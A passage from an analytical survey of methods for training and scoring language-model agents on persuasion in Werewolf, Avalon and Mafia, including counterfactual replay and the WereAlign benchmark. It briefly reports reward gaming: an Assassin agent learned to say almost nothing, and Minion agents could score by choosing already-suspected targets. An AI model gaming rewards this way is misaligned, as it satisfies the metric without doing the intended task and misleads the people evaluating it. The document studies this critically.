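Suppose the agent's goal is to get a team approved. If one of four listeners would have approved the team before the agent's response and three approve it afterward, the shift is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5.

The reward included the shift but depended mainly on whether the final vote went the intended way, so an agent whose listeners already agreed could earn a reward with an empty remark.

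In a second task, the agent played One Night Werewolf as the Minion, who knows who the werewolf is and wins if the werewolf's side wins. The Minion chose a target and earned a reward when the other players' final votes went to that target and not to the werewolf. The other players did not vote beforehand, so the Minion could score well just by picking someone they already suspected.

The table shows how much five small models improved between the first 20 and last 20 steps of training.

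| Model | Team vote went as intended | Votes fell on the Minion's target | Werewolf's side won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +21.3% | +11.8% | +16.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | +18.1% | +5.8% | +5.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | +16.3% | +28.7% | +48.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +12.5% | +3.2% | +6.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | +10.6% | +2.1% | +4.1% |

Every model improved on both tasks. In the Avalon task, the shifts in listeners' votes also grew, so the agents were not just benefiting from votes that would have favored them anyway. Neither task had a control in which listeners voted twice without a new message. Random vote changes would affect the start and end of training equally, so they are unlikely to explain the improvement, but they make it hard to interpret the shift after any one message.

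Training on wins alone did work for one role. In Avalon, the Assassin can win the game for the evil side by correctly guessing at the end which player is Merlin, a good player with secret knowledge. When the researchers trained an agent only as the Assassin, its win rate rose steadily. Its responses also became shorter, and it often just agreed briefly during the missions and focused on the final guess. It had learned from the reward that most of its speeches didn't matter. An agent can therefore have a high win rate while saying almost nothing of interest.

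Wins can also be a useful training signal in other set-ups. In *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on examples, then rewarded them for game outcomes. Qwen3-4B's win rate against a much larger model rose from 33% to 81% on the three games it trained on, and from 39% to 54% on three others. The examples may have given the model enough skill to learn from wins, which would explain why Zhang and colleagues saw less progress without that first stage.

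In their most successful experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained all the players on the villagers' side together. The reward combined correct guesses about hidden roles, influence on votes, and useful events such as voting out a werewolf, with penalties for invalid output and for leaking secrets. It did not include winning, but the villagers' win rate still rose from about 25% to almost 100% in six-player games, and from about 10% to at least 95% in nine-player games. The trained players also won between 72% and 96% of 100 games against each of nine other models playing as the werewolves.

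The earlier and later agents differed in more than whether they were rewarded for influence or for wins. The earlier agents trained alone, in random roles, among players that did not learn, while the later agents had a whole team learning with them. The researchers mention that wins were also an unstable reward in preliminary runs of the later kind, but report those runs in less detail. The two rewards also overlap in Werewolf, because the villagers win by voting out all the werewolves, so a reward for voting one out already rewards part of a win.

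The full games also measured influence differently, by whether other players' votes went the way an agent intended, with no vote taken beforehand. Most of those players were copies of the same trained model, which may vote alike because they reach the same conclusion from the same discussion, even if none persuades another. The Avalon task gives better evidence that a message had an effect because it included a first vote for comparison.

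The paper includes an unfinished result from a separate test of identifying hidden roles in Avalon. In early runs, DeepSeek-7B became better at spotting evil players but misjudged good ones more often. The researchers were rerunning the experiment with a different reward and describe the published curve as a placeholder, so this result should not count as evidence. The results in the table do not depend on it.

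### Ratings of the trained players

To see whether the improvement was visible in whole games, Zhang and colleagues had evaluators rate nine-player games from before and after the joint training. Evaluators saw the roles, speeches, votes and night actions, along with the village players' private beliefs and intentions, but not which version of the model was playing. They rated each game from 1 to 5 on five qualities and were told not to give a high score just because the villagers won. Each version received 89 ratings.

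| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Overall value | 1.43 | 2.52 |
| Reading other players | 1.35 | 2.25 |
| Influence and coordination | 1.54 | 2.70 |
| Human-like play | 1.64 | 2.00 |
| Strategic correctness | 1.21 | 2.38 |

In 74 matched pairs of games, the trained version scored higher overall in 42, lower in 7 and the same in 25. All five improvements except the one in human-like play (p = 0.067) were statistically significant. The researchers note that trained agents still repeated accusations and changed their suspicions abruptly. As in AIWolfDial, agents that played well did not necessarily sound natural. Every average score was still below the middle of the scale after training.

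It is unclear who gave these ratings. The paper says that all 178 came from invited human participants but does not say how many people took part or how well they agreed. It also reports a check that excludes games against Qwen3.7-Plus because that opponent overlapped with the "evaluator model family", which suggests that a model may have supplied some of the ratings. The 74 matched pairs account for 148 ratings, and possibly a model gave those and people gave the other 30. Until the researchers clarify this, the ratings are weak evidence of what human observers think.

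### Replaying a day with one speaker changed

A before-and-after vote cannot show what the listeners would have done if the speaker had said something else. Counterfactual replay can, at least when the players are programs. Li and colleagues used it for the tests of style described in the first section. Their agents first choose the content of a speech in a fixed format, for example a recommendation that Player 2 vote against Player 1, and then put it into words. The researchers could therefore change the words and leave the content alone. The procedure has five steps:

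1. Play a complete game and save its state at the start of each day.
2. Choose one living player whose speeches will change.
3. Replay the day twice without rewriting anything. These are the control replays.
4. Replay it with that player's speeches rewritten. Every replay reuses the same model responses up to the first changed speech, so that differences can arise only after it.
5. Count how many of the other players' votes differ from the original day, and subtract the number that differ in the controls.

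A program checked that each rewrite kept the same players, action and reasons. If a rewrite failed twice, the agent used its original words. The researchers repeated the procedure for every living player on every day of 30 games, which gave 289 combinations of player and day.

Leaving out the controls would greatly overstate the effect of plainer English on votes. When a speaker used plainer English, about 16.3% of the other players' votes differed from the original day, but so did 14.2% in the controls. Subtracting the control rate gives an estimated effect of 2.1 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 4.8.

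The larger effect of about 4 points, mentioned earlier, comes from comparing plain or rich English with a neutral paraphrase instead of the control. About half of this apparent effect arises because the paraphrase happened to change slightly fewer votes than the control did. The finding of no effect on trust is firmer. Other players rated the speaker's reliability from 1 to 10, and the intervals rule out an average effect of more than about 0.03 points on how much those ratings changed.

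Counting changed votes does not show whether a speech was persuasive. If one player switches from Ana to Ben and another from Ben to Ana, two votes have changed but the totals are the same. A score for speech must therefore also record which way votes move. In a further analysis, speakers using plainer English received 0.09 more votes against them per day than speakers using the neutral paraphrase. In normal play, a speaker receives about one such vote per day. The difference could be due to chance, and the speakers using plainer English were no more likely to be eliminated.

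The 4,335 replays cost about $195, or 4.5 cents each. Detecting a five-point gain between two speeches takes 1,500 replays of each version, so one comparison would cost about $135, and more if each replay continued to the end of the game. That is affordable for a few important moments but not for every speech in a large contest.

### Twenty versions of one speech

Researchers can also change what a player says and replay the game from that point. Karpov and colleagues did this at 11 voting decisions, including Dana's. For each decision, a model wrote 500 possible utterances. The researchers selected 19 that differed widely in meaning and in whom the speaker voted for, added the original, and continued the game once from each of the 20.

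| How the researchers chose the decisions | Decisions | Continuations | Villager wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter opposed a non-Mafia player despite privately naming a Mafia member | 3 | 60 | 3 |
| Voter opposed a non-Mafia player and had named no Mafia member | 5 | 100 | 6 |
| At random | 3 | 60 | 17 |

The villagers won 26 of the 220 continuations, or 12%. All 11 continuations with the original utterance ended in Mafia wins. The experiment had no control replays, so these results don't show that better speeches could have saved any of the games. The villagers won three of Dana's 20 continuations. If they had a 12% chance of winning whatever Dana said, they would win at least three about 44% of the time, so those wins are no evidence that the wording mattered.

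To show whether particular utterances caused the wins, the researchers would need to run each version several times, keeping Dana's vote fixed and varying only the argument for it. Karpov and colleagues present the replays as a way to find cases worth investigating and acknowledge that estimating effects requires repeated controls.

### Which listeners, and for what reasons

Almost all of these measurements, like most of this research, cover how language models influence one another. Zhang and colleagues warn that success against many models does not establish success with people, who may interpret confidence and deception differently. Du and Zhang's students followed the sheriff less often than model players did, which is slight evidence of such a difference.

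Testing the same speeches on people would be much more expensive. Researchers can restart a model from a saved point as often as they like, but a person who has heard Ben's accusation will remember it. Each person could therefore judge only one version of a speech, and each version would need a separate group. Detecting a rise from 50% to 55% in the share of people voting against Ana would require about 1,570 people per group.

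A large effect also doesn't show that the listeners had good reason to change their minds. In one of Foaster's games, the seer, Alice, correctly reported that the newly elected mayor, Charlie, was a werewolf. Charlie called the report a rushed accusation that would divide the village but did not answer the evidence, and the players voted Alice out. His reply was excellent play for a werewolf, and any measure of influence should score it highly, even though the villagers who followed him reasoned badly.

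The gap that Mikami and Yamato found between influence and judgement may also make villagers lose games. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B different instructions for playing the villagers' side, without any training. It won 21% of games with ordinary instructions and only 12% when they told it to plan how to influence others. When they also told it to work out who the werewolves were, it won 34%. Confirming the drop from 21% to 12% would take about 270 games per condition, and not every model showed it. The researchers attribute the drop to more persuasive players rallying the village behind mistaken suspicions.

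One remedy is to credit village players only for moving votes towards real werewolves, but this can score a hunch the same as an accusation based on evidence. Suppose Ben is a werewolf, and Omar accuses him on a hunch while Ana accuses him because she inspected him during the night. If each moves two votes, they get the same score. To tell them apart, a scorer has to consider what each player knew when they spoke, which the votes do not record.

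## Reference-based scoring: how human games become multiple-choice questions

Reference-based scoring gives a language model credit when its answer matches one taken from human play. Song and colleagues proposed this approach in October 2025, using game records that show what a skilled player chose at a particular moment, after hearing particular speeches.

Most studies used self-play, which in the view of Song and colleagues produced formulaic speeches and isolated anecdotes. They argue that without good records of human games, researchers had nothing to compare those speeches with and so relied on subjective scores or coarse measures such as how long a player survived. Song and colleagues therefore collected human games in a dataset, WereBench, and devised a method, WereAlign, for turning them into multiple-choice questions.

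Chess students sometimes train in a similar way. They cover the moves of a master's game, guess the next one, and check it against what the master played, so they need no teacher to mark their guesses. Two good Werewolf players would word the same speech differently, so WereAlign describes each choice as an action, such as "claim to be the seer and accuse Ana", and offers it among nine options.

The model only picks a letter, so anyone marking its answer will give the same mark. The test also needs no opponents, and a wrong answer, unlike a lost game, points to a particular moment. Whether the scores are valid depends on the games and on how the researchers turned them into questions.

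### Eighty games of *Panda Kill*

The games come from *Panda Kill*, a televised Chinese Werewolf show. TheTVDB's *Panda Kill* (2019) dates the first episode to September 2016 and lists its length as 100 minutes. WereBench has more than 80 games, 48 players and over 100 hours of video. If every game had the show's usual twelve seats, each player took part in about 20 games on average, so the dataset covers a fairly small group of regulars in depth.

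The games use 15 variants of the rules. Some include an elder, who can silence another player, or a White Wolf King, who can eliminate himself during the day and take someone with him. Others have a pair of lovers, who die together. The players also elect a sheriff, whose vote counts as one and a half. These differences affect what makes a good argument. For example, if Player 5 dies and Player 12 survives, they were not lovers, but pointing this out is useless in a game without lovers.

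Song and colleagues used Feishu, a suite of office software, to transcribe the broadcasts and label each utterance with its speaker. Feishu also produced written summaries of the games as if they were meetings. A language model then combined the videos, transcripts and summaries into a log of each game, with every player's role, night actions, conduct in the sheriff's election, speeches and last words. People verified the data, and the researchers marked the decisive moments.

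Song and colleagues report agreement of 0.97 and 0.93 on the speaker labels and the game logs. This is good evidence that the dataset correctly records who spoke and what happened, which matters because a mislabelled speaker could reverse the meaning of an accusation. The figures provide no evidence about the quality of the speeches, since two people can agree that Ben called Ana a werewolf and still disagree about whether he should have.

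Song and colleagues count 32.4 million tokens of speech in the dataset, a token being a word, a character or a piece of one. That seems too many for 100 hours of video, since it works out to 90 tokens a second. In the recordings that Wu and colleagues collected, players averaged about 500 characters in 90 seconds, or fewer than six a second. The total may count the same text several times, or the video may run far longer than 100 hours.

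Wu and colleagues' FanLang-9 dataset is much larger than WereBench, with about 18,800 online games and 260,000 speeches, but they collected it to train an AI player, not to supply an answer key. *Werewolf Among Us* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) labels 26,647 utterances from 199 games by persuasion strategy, such as accusation or defence. These labels identify the kind of speech but not whether it was good play.

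Records of human play were therefore scarce in October 2025, but they existed. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025) describes another 331 games, with 3,759 speeches and 3,875 votes, that 17 expert players annotated for training a model. Song and colleagues' bigger departure was to treat a winner's choices as correct. Other researchers could do the same with FanLang-9, where the villagers' side won 9,293 games and the werewolves 9,554, but they would need a rule for deciding which of the winners to follow.

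### From a moment in a game to nine options

Song and colleagues mainly follow the MVP, the player named most valuable on the winning side. Suppose Ben was the MVP of the five-player game in which he, as the werewolf, falsely claimed to be the seer. To make a question from that game, the researchers first need a moment when he had a real choice, such as just after Ana announced that she was the seer and that Omar was safe. Much of what people say in these games would not provide such a moment. In the games that Lai and colleagues studied, about 40% of utterances contained none of the six persuasion strategies.

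The model then receives only what was public at that moment, *t*. Song and colleagues write this context as

*C*ₜ = ⟨*R*, *H*, *S*⟩

where *R* is the rules and role claims, *H* is the public record of votes and night deaths, and *S* is everything the players have said so far. The context leaves out hidden roles and the host's commentary. The question itself may tell the model which role it is playing, as in one example that begins by making the model Player 9, a wolf.

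A language model writes the questions from the game log. Its instructions call for six questions in each of five categories, or 30 per game, so 80 games would yield 2,400 if the researchers discarded none. Every question puts the model being tested in a numbered seat at a stated point in the game and specifies the last utterance it may read. That context must be enough to answer the question without revealing the answer. The instructions give priority to questions that follow the MVP, but questions may also follow other winners or players who made an important decision at a turning point.

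Another prompt has a model check the wording for leaks. For example, a question for Eva that called Ana "the real seer" would reveal what Eva has to work out. The model rewrites such questions to describe what happened in neutral terms.

The reference answer is the option that counts as correct. For a question about what to do, a language model writes it by paraphrasing what the MVP said or did next. Ben's "I am the seer, I checked Ana, she is the werewolf" becomes "claim to be the seer and report Ana as a werewolf". The paraphrase removes the human wording, which might otherwise make the correct option stand out from the other eight, which a model wrote.

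Those eight are distractors, wrong options written to look plausible. Song and colleagues produce them in two ways. The first is to change the assumed roles of one or two players, the available information (by deleting an important speech or vote), or the side that the action should help, and then find the best action in the changed game. The second is to keep the original context but reason about it badly, for instance by trusting a player for being friendly or by overlooking a contradiction.

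The table applies these methods to Ben's decision. The options are invented, and a full question would have four more distractors.

| Option | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Claim to be the seer and report Ana as a werewolf | Reference answer: what Ben did |
| Ask Ana why she inspected Omar, and take no side yet | Changed role: sensible if Ben were a villager |
| Say there is nothing to go on, and suggest voting for the quietest player | Deleted information: sensible if Ana had not spoken |
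| Back Ana, and propose voting only among the players she has not cleared | Changed side: helps the villagers |
| Praise Ana's honesty, and count on her to trust you in return | Biased reasoning: treats friendliness as loyalty |

Questioning Ana leaves her claim unopposed, and if she survives the night she can inspect Ben. The option is still tempting because an innocent player might do the same, and it commits Ben to nothing. Backing her is risky because anyone who believes her has only three suspects left (Ben, Chloe and Eva), though it looks safe because it puts Ben on the side of the most credible player. The false claim gives the others a reason to doubt Ana before they start narrowing down the suspects.

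These arguments support Ben's choice, but the reference answer counts as correct only because it is what the MVP did. After generating the options, Song and colleagues run what they call a self-consistency check, meant to remove any question with more than one best answer.

A model that guesses at random will get one question in nine right, or about 11%. Song and colleagues put each question to a model five times, in separate runs, and count an unreadable answer as wrong. They then calculate the model's accuracy in each of the five categories, *a*₁ to *a*₅, and average them:

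speech score = (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + *a*₃ + *a*₄ + *a*₅) / 5

Each category has the same weight, even if some have more questions than others.

### Five kinds of right answer

Song and colleagues call the five categories dimensions of social ability and give them names that suggest a speaker's skills. The instructions for writing the questions show more precisely what each category tests. The examples below are shortened versions of questions in the paper.

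| Dimension | What counts as correct | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Role inference | The player's real role | Player 9 gives a clear, accurate analysis on the first day. What role does this suggest? |
| Strategic judgement | What happened next in the game | You are the last wolf, facing the witch, the guard and one villager. What gives you a chance? |
| Deception reasoning | A logical error or a conflict with the facts | The sheriff explains why the wolves killed Player 5. What is the weakest link? |
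| Persuasive statements | The motive that best fits the context and the speaker's position | You are a wolf and say that only a wolf would rally votes as Player 12 did. Why? |
| Counterfactual trade-off | A direct consequence that really occurred | The others vote you, the witch, out in a runoff. What follows? |

Ben's false claim would be a strategic judgement question. This dimension comes closest to testing whether a model would do what a successful human did, and it covers votes and the use of special powers as well as speech.

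The correct answers to role inference questions come from the game record, not the MVP's opinion, so they are reliable provided the researchers identified the roles correctly. If Player 9 was the guard, "guard" is correct even if the MVP took him for a werewolf.

The record is less decisive for deception reasoning. It can show that a player contradicted an earlier statement or knew something an innocent player could not have known. But a bad argument may have several flaws, and someone has to judge which is most serious.

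Persuasive statements require still more interpretation. The model has to explain what a speaker was trying to achieve, for example by shifting blame, calming someone down or setting two players against each other. Despite the name, it does not have to persuade anyone. A video shows what the speaker said and how the others reacted, but not the motive, so the question writer has to infer it from the situation.

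People do not always agree even on simpler descriptions of persuasion. Lai and colleagues trained three annotators to recognise their six strategies, discussing disagreements and repeating the exercise until agreement was acceptable for every strategy. In the final round, agreement ranged from 0.60 to 0.90 on Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance. Agreement was highest when players stated their own role and, in one of the two sets of videos, lowest when they presented evidence. These annotators only had to name what an utterance did, which is probably easier than choosing the speaker's main motive from nine similar descriptions.

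The name "counterfactual trade-off" is also misleading. Counterfactual questions are normally about something that did not happen, but under the instructions these questions must be about the result of a real action, and the correct answer must be something the action caused. At least one printed example breaks this rule. The sheriff has forced a vote against Player 4, and the model has to say what would have happened if the sheriff had followed the witch's advice and targeted Player 8. No recording can show that, so the reference answer has to be someone's prediction.

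### Matching votes and naming opponents

WereAlign also tests two decisions without offering nine options. The first is vote alignment. The model says whom it would vote to eliminate, and Song and colleagues check whether the MVP voted for the same player in that round:

vote alignment = votes that match the MVP's / all votes tested

The second is opponent-role inference. The model predicts which players belong to the other faction, and the researchers compare its answer with the true roles. This task resembles that of the lie detectors described earlier, except that the model reads the game from one player's perspective.

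A model can score low on vote alignment and high on opponent-role inference. Suppose the villagers' side had won the five-player game and Omar had been the MVP. He mistakenly voted for Eva on the first day and voted for Ben on the second. A model in Omar's seat that votes for Ben on both days gets only 50% for vote alignment, although its first vote was better than his. If it also names both members of the opposing faction, Ben as the werewolf and Chloe as the possessed, it gets full marks for opponent-role inference.

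Mistakes like Omar's are common. In FanLang-9, villager-side players other than the seer voted for a werewolf only about half the time. Werewolves voted for their own teammates 15.7% of the time, which Wu and colleagues interpret as an attempt to pass as villagers. An MVP presumably votes better than the average player, but a model that matches an MVP's vote has not necessarily found a werewolf. If the MVP is a werewolf, that vote may even be against a teammate.

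### Is Player 7 the witch?

In one of the paper's role-inference questions, Player 3 states flatly on the first day that Player 7 is not the witch. The model, answering as Player 9, has to decide what this short remark suggests about Player 3.

Under Wu and colleagues' rules for their online games, the witch can save herself only on the first night. The host announces who died but not why, and if nobody dies, the villagers do not learn whom the werewolves attacked. The options imply that nobody died on the first night of this game and that Player 7 might be a witch who had saved herself.

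Suppose the werewolves had really attacked Player 5. Then Player 7 could not have saved herself from them, and every werewolf would know it. An ordinary villager would not know this, and so might doubt that Player 7 was the witch but could not rule it out.

One option follows this reasoning and describes Player 3 as very likely a wolf, because only the wolves knew the target and could be certain that Player 7 had not saved herself. If Player 3 was a wolf, this is the reference answer, and it is stronger than the others because it explains his certainty. Hugo, the werewolf in Foaster's game who mentioned the attack on Alice, made the same kind of slip.

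In one tempting distractor, Player 3 is a good player because he cautiously abstained from a vote. A model called K2-Think chose this option, citing Player 3's claim to be an ordinary villager and his remark that he had not dared to take a side. Both fit a villager, but a werewolf could say the same things just as easily, and neither explains how Player 3 could be sure about Player 7. The option resembles the distractors that come from biased reasoning, since it relies on reading a modest manner as a sign of innocence.

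In another distractor, Player 3 is the witch. This is a better guess, because the real witch would also know for certain that Player 7 was not the witch. However, Player 3 had said he was a villager. The real witch might have said this to hide her role, but contradicting Player 7 so firmly would have drawn the werewolves' attention to her.

The deduction makes it likely that Player 3 is a wolf but doesn't prove it, because he could also have been bluffing, as another option suggests. A careful player in Player 9's position might strongly suspect him and still consider the witch possible. WereAlign accepts only one letter, and under its rule for role inference, Player 3's real role determines which one is correct.

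## What reference-based scores show and what they leave out

Song and colleagues tested 15 language models, all released in 2025. The strongest, Gemini-2.5-Pro, chose the reference answer to 72% of the speech questions, and the weakest, GPT-5-nano, to 32%. The ranking is out of date because it includes none of the leading models of December 2026, but the scores still help to show what the test measures.

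### Fifteen models from 2025

| Model | Speech score | Vote alignment | Opponent-role inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.720 | 0.733 | 0.561 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.614 | 0.642 | 0.434 |
| GPT-5 | 0.603 | 0.618 | 0.616 |
| GLM-4.5 | 0.603 | 0.539 | 0.537 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.602 | 0.782 | 0.580 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.576 | 0.485 | 0.507 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.555 | 0.685 | 0.586 |
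| GPT-5-mini | 0.488 | 0.552 | 0.575 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.488 | 0.600 | 0.472 |
| Llama-4-Scout | 0.474 | 0.503 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.467 | 0.576 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.443 | 0.388 | 0.349 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.362 | 0.509 | 0.435 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.358 | 0.255 | 0.264 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.317 | 0.364 | 0.496 |

Eight of the 15 models scored below 0.50 on the speech questions. GPT-5-nano did almost three times as well as random guessing, which would be right 11% of the time with nine options, though Song and colleagues describe it as close to random. A model that always ruled out six wrong options and guessed among the other three would score about 0.33.

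Each model's scores varied little between its five runs, and Song and colleagues conclude that the evaluation is stable and reliable. The repeated runs show that a model answers the same questions consistently, but they do not show how much its score would change with questions from other games. If the test has about 2,400 questions, the margin of error on a speech score is about 2 percentage points either way, so the four models between 0.602 and 0.614 are effectively tied.

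The vote scores are much less precise. All 15 match multiples of 1/165 to three decimal places, as they would if 33 votes were each tested five times. The dataset has more than 80 games, so the researchers probably tested votes from only some of them. With 33 votes, the margin of error is about 17 points either way, and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's lead over Gemini-2.5-Pro is fewer than two votes.

Two of the published standard deviations cannot be right. GPT-5's vote score has a standard deviation of 0.60, but five scores between 0 and 1 cannot vary that much. Gemini-2.5-Flash's average speech score has a standard deviation of 0.09, but none of the five categories it averages has one above 0.06. Like the dataset's implausible token count, these are probably reporting errors, and they do not affect the ranking.

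### Which questions were hard

The averages in this table are calculated from the published scores of all 15 models.

| Category | Lowest | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasive statements | 0.346 | 0.62 | 0.877 |
| Strategic judgement | 0.384 | 0.59 | 0.769 |
| Deception reasoning | 0.233 | 0.46 | 0.695 |
| Counterfactual trade-off | 0.293 | 0.45 | 0.637 |
| Role inference | 0.282 | 0.44 | 0.620 |

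Song and colleagues conclude that the models are fluent but struggle with strategy, especially deception and counterfactual reasoning. The scores give little support for this. The questions about persuasive statements test whether a model recognises a speaker's motive, not whether the model is fluent. Strategic judgement, the category closest to choosing a good move, was the second easiest, and role inference was as hard as deception and counterfactual reasoning.

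A low average may also reflect the questions more than the ability they test. Distractors can be closer to the right answer in one category than in another, and some reference answers are less certain than others. For example, no model could reliably match a reference answer that is someone's prediction of what would have happened if the sheriff had targeted a different player.

Role inference and the separate test of opponent-role inference both require a model to work out hidden roles, so they should rank models similarly if they measure that ability. However, their rank correlation is only about 0.55. Role inference has a correlation of about 0.92 with the persuasive statements category, which tests something else but uses the same nine-option format.

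The format therefore seems to matter more than the ability named in the heading. All five categories may largely reflect general reasoning, or skill at ruling out answer options that a model wrote. DeepSeek-R1, for example, came second on the speech questions but identified opponents less accurately than GPT-5-nano, which came last on those questions. The evidence covers only 15 models. If the test of opponent roles is as small as the test of votes, chance would also have lowered its correlation.

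### Rule reminders and neutral summaries

Song and colleagues suspected that models fail because they misunderstand unusual rules or because other players' forceful speeches lead them to bad choices. They tested both explanations on six models. In one version of the test, they put a sentence or two from the rulebook before each question. In another, they replaced the players' speeches with neutral summaries, which kept the claims, votes and speakers' names but removed commands. People checked the summaries for accuracy.

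The table shows the change in each model's score in percentage points. The decision score is the average of vote alignment and opponent-role inference.

| Model | Speech, with rule reminder | Speech, with summaries | Decisions, with rule reminder | Decisions, with summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | +1.8 | +0.1 | −1.0 | +0.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | +1.1 | +0.2 | −0.5 | +1.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | +1.2 | −2.7 | −0.1 | +3.3 |
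| GPT-5 | +0.6 | −1.1 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | +0.1 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.2 | −3.4 | −1.4 | +2.9 |

These figures come from the scores because some of the researchers' reported percentage changes do not match the scores. For instance, they report a 4.1% fall in GPT-5-nano's decision score with summaries, although the score rose from 0.430 to 0.432.

The researchers conclude that reminders help weaker models with the speech questions and that summaries generally improve decisions. Both effects are small, and the design makes them hard to confirm. Each model saw only one version of each question, so that it couldn't remember the others, and some of the change may therefore come from differences between the questions. Starting the model afresh for each question would also have prevented this, and would have let it answer every version, making the comparison much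 more precise. With only 33 votes, changing one moves the decision score by 1.5 points, so two votes could account for nearly all of Gemini-2.5-Flash's gain.

The most informative result is that the speech scores changed little when summaries replaced the original speeches. For four of the six models, the change was about a point or less. Evidently most of the questions can be answered from what the players claimed and did, with little sense of how they said it. That is reasonable for a test of reasoning, but it means the "speech" score reflects very little about the language of the speeches. DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini-2.5-Flash did somewhat worse with summaries, possibly because the original wording contained clues to the speakers' motives. Separate results for each category would help test this.

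### Choosing a plan without delivering it

The speech questions also don't require the model to speak, and one published example shows how much this leaves out. The model plays Player 7, who is secretly a Mechanical Wolf and can kill twice a night once the other wolves are gone. In this version, a wolf can sacrifice himself during the day, which immediately starts the night.

The human Player 7 claimed to be the guard. He argued that if he and the others under suspicion were wolves, they would already have won. Then he dared the wolves to sacrifice one of their own and kill Player 11, and to sacrifice another the next day. The villagers could take this as an innocent man's defiance, while his partners could recognise it as an instruction. The reference answer describes the move as implicitly telling Player 4 to sacrifice himself and pointing out two targets.

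A model can pick that option without being able to write such a speech. The hard part was finding words that his partners would understand and the villagers would not, and the option already summarises those words. Removing the wording makes the answer easy to mark but leaves most of the skill untested here.

Song and colleagues could fairly reply that good speech starts with a good plan. If Ben decides to support Ana's claim to be the seer, speaking well will only help the villagers. They also describe the questions as testing whether a model can adopt an appropriate stance, which is narrower and more accurate than "speech evaluation". A high score may therefore be necessary for playing well, but it is not sufficient.

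In other fields, models do worse when they have to produce an answer than when they can pick one. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that accuracy on news questions was higher with multiple choice than without it, by 11 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 points for GPT-4o mini, an older and weaker model. *From Small to Large* (2026) found a similar pattern on medical questions, where removing the options widened the gap between small models and their larger counterparts from 10.1 to 13.4 points.

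Those questions have answers that a grader can check, so the effect may be larger or smaller in Werewolf. If the pattern holds, WereAlign overstates what all the models can do and makes weak models look closer to strong ones than they are. Researchers could check this by asking each model for an actual speech at the same point in the game and having people identify the plan behind it. They could then use counterfactual replay, at least with model listeners, to see whether the speech worked.

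### Answering without the game

Models can sometimes find the right option without reading the question. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports 51% accuracy on a test of questions about images when the model saw only the ten answer options for each question. Guessing would give 10%. The researchers also suspect that such shortcuts are more common when language models write the options, and a language model wrote all the wrong options in WereAlign.

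Some of the published WereAlign questions have weaknesses. In one, the model plays the White Wolf King, but an option describes what "you" would do as the prophet (another name for the seer), so a model can rule it out without knowing anything about the game. Another question asks why a wolf accused Player 12 of inciting the others. The option that Qwen3-32B chose is 34 words long, and none of the other eight has more than 27. If that option is the reference answer, its length is a partial clue.

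Even if a multiple-choice question can be answered from its options alone, a model shown the question may answer it properly, as *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* acknowledges. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) found that models did better than chance when shown only the options, but that reasoning improved their accuracy more when they could also see the question. This suggests that the models did not use the extra reasoning mainly to exploit the options.

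Song and colleagues don't report scores for models that saw the options without the game. Those scores would be a better baseline than 11%. If GPT-5-nano could reach 0.30 from the options alone, its score of 0.317 would be almost no evidence that it understood the games, but the same score would be an achievement for a small model if the options alone got it only to 0.12.

Kang and colleagues ran a related check on their test of true, false and neutral statements. They removed the conversation before each statement and tested GPT-4o-mini again. On the novice games, its accuracy on the true and false statements, which are the ones that matter, fell from 39.4% to 13.4%, so it had needed the conversation to classify them. Yet its overall accuracy rose from 66.3% to 72.2%, which on its own would suggest that the conversation was only a distraction.

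Kang and colleagues calculate that a program that always answered "neutral" would score 84.5% because so many of the statements are neutral. It would outscore all 12 models they tested without identifying any lies. WereAlign's nine options do not have this problem, but its overall average could hide a similar one if the options give away the answers in only some categories.

### One winner's choice

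The reference answer to a strategic question is what the MVP did, but a player may win despite a poor decision. Suppose half of all players make the better of two moves, and that move gives them a 55% chance of winning instead of 45%. Then 55% of the winners made the better move, compared with 50% of all players, so a win is very weak evidence that a player chose well.

Being named MVP is stronger evidence, since someone judged that player the most valuable. But that judgement is a human opinion, of the kind Song and colleagues wanted to replace. Their method moves the subjective step from rating each speech to choosing which players to imitate.

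There are good reasons to use these players' choices as the reference. The players on *Panda Kill* are experienced, and their choices had consequences for them, unlike an evaluator's marks. Their occasional lucky mistakes lower every model's score and should not favour any particular model much. But habits that the players share will not cancel out, and a model may lose marks for a sound move that players on the show rarely make. Song and colleagues acknowledge that one television programme may not represent other styles of play or other cultures.

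A larger problem is that several moves may be equally good. Researchers often face this problem when they compare a chatbot's reply with a person's. If someone says, "I failed my driving test," both "Oh no, what happened?" and "You'll pass next time" are good replies, although they have no words in common. One remedy is to collect replies from several people and give credit for resembling any of them. Even then, a chatbot may give a good reply that none of them gave.

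WereAlign avoids differences in wording by describing actions, but it still accepts only one action as correct. In the question about the last wolf, who faces the witch, the guard and one villager, two of the nine options have the wolf pose as a villager, criticise the witch and try to have her voted out. In two others, he claims to be the guard. A model that chooses one option from either pair when the reference answer is the other gets no credit, even though the two plans are nearly the same.

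To see how this affects scores, suppose three of the nine options are sound, and skilled players choose them 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. One such player's choice becomes the reference answer. The chance that another player of equal skill makes the same choice is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38

This player scores 38% on such questions by the test's standard, while a model that always picks the most popular move scores 50%. The model scores higher than the skilled players because its choices are more conventional, not because it plays better.

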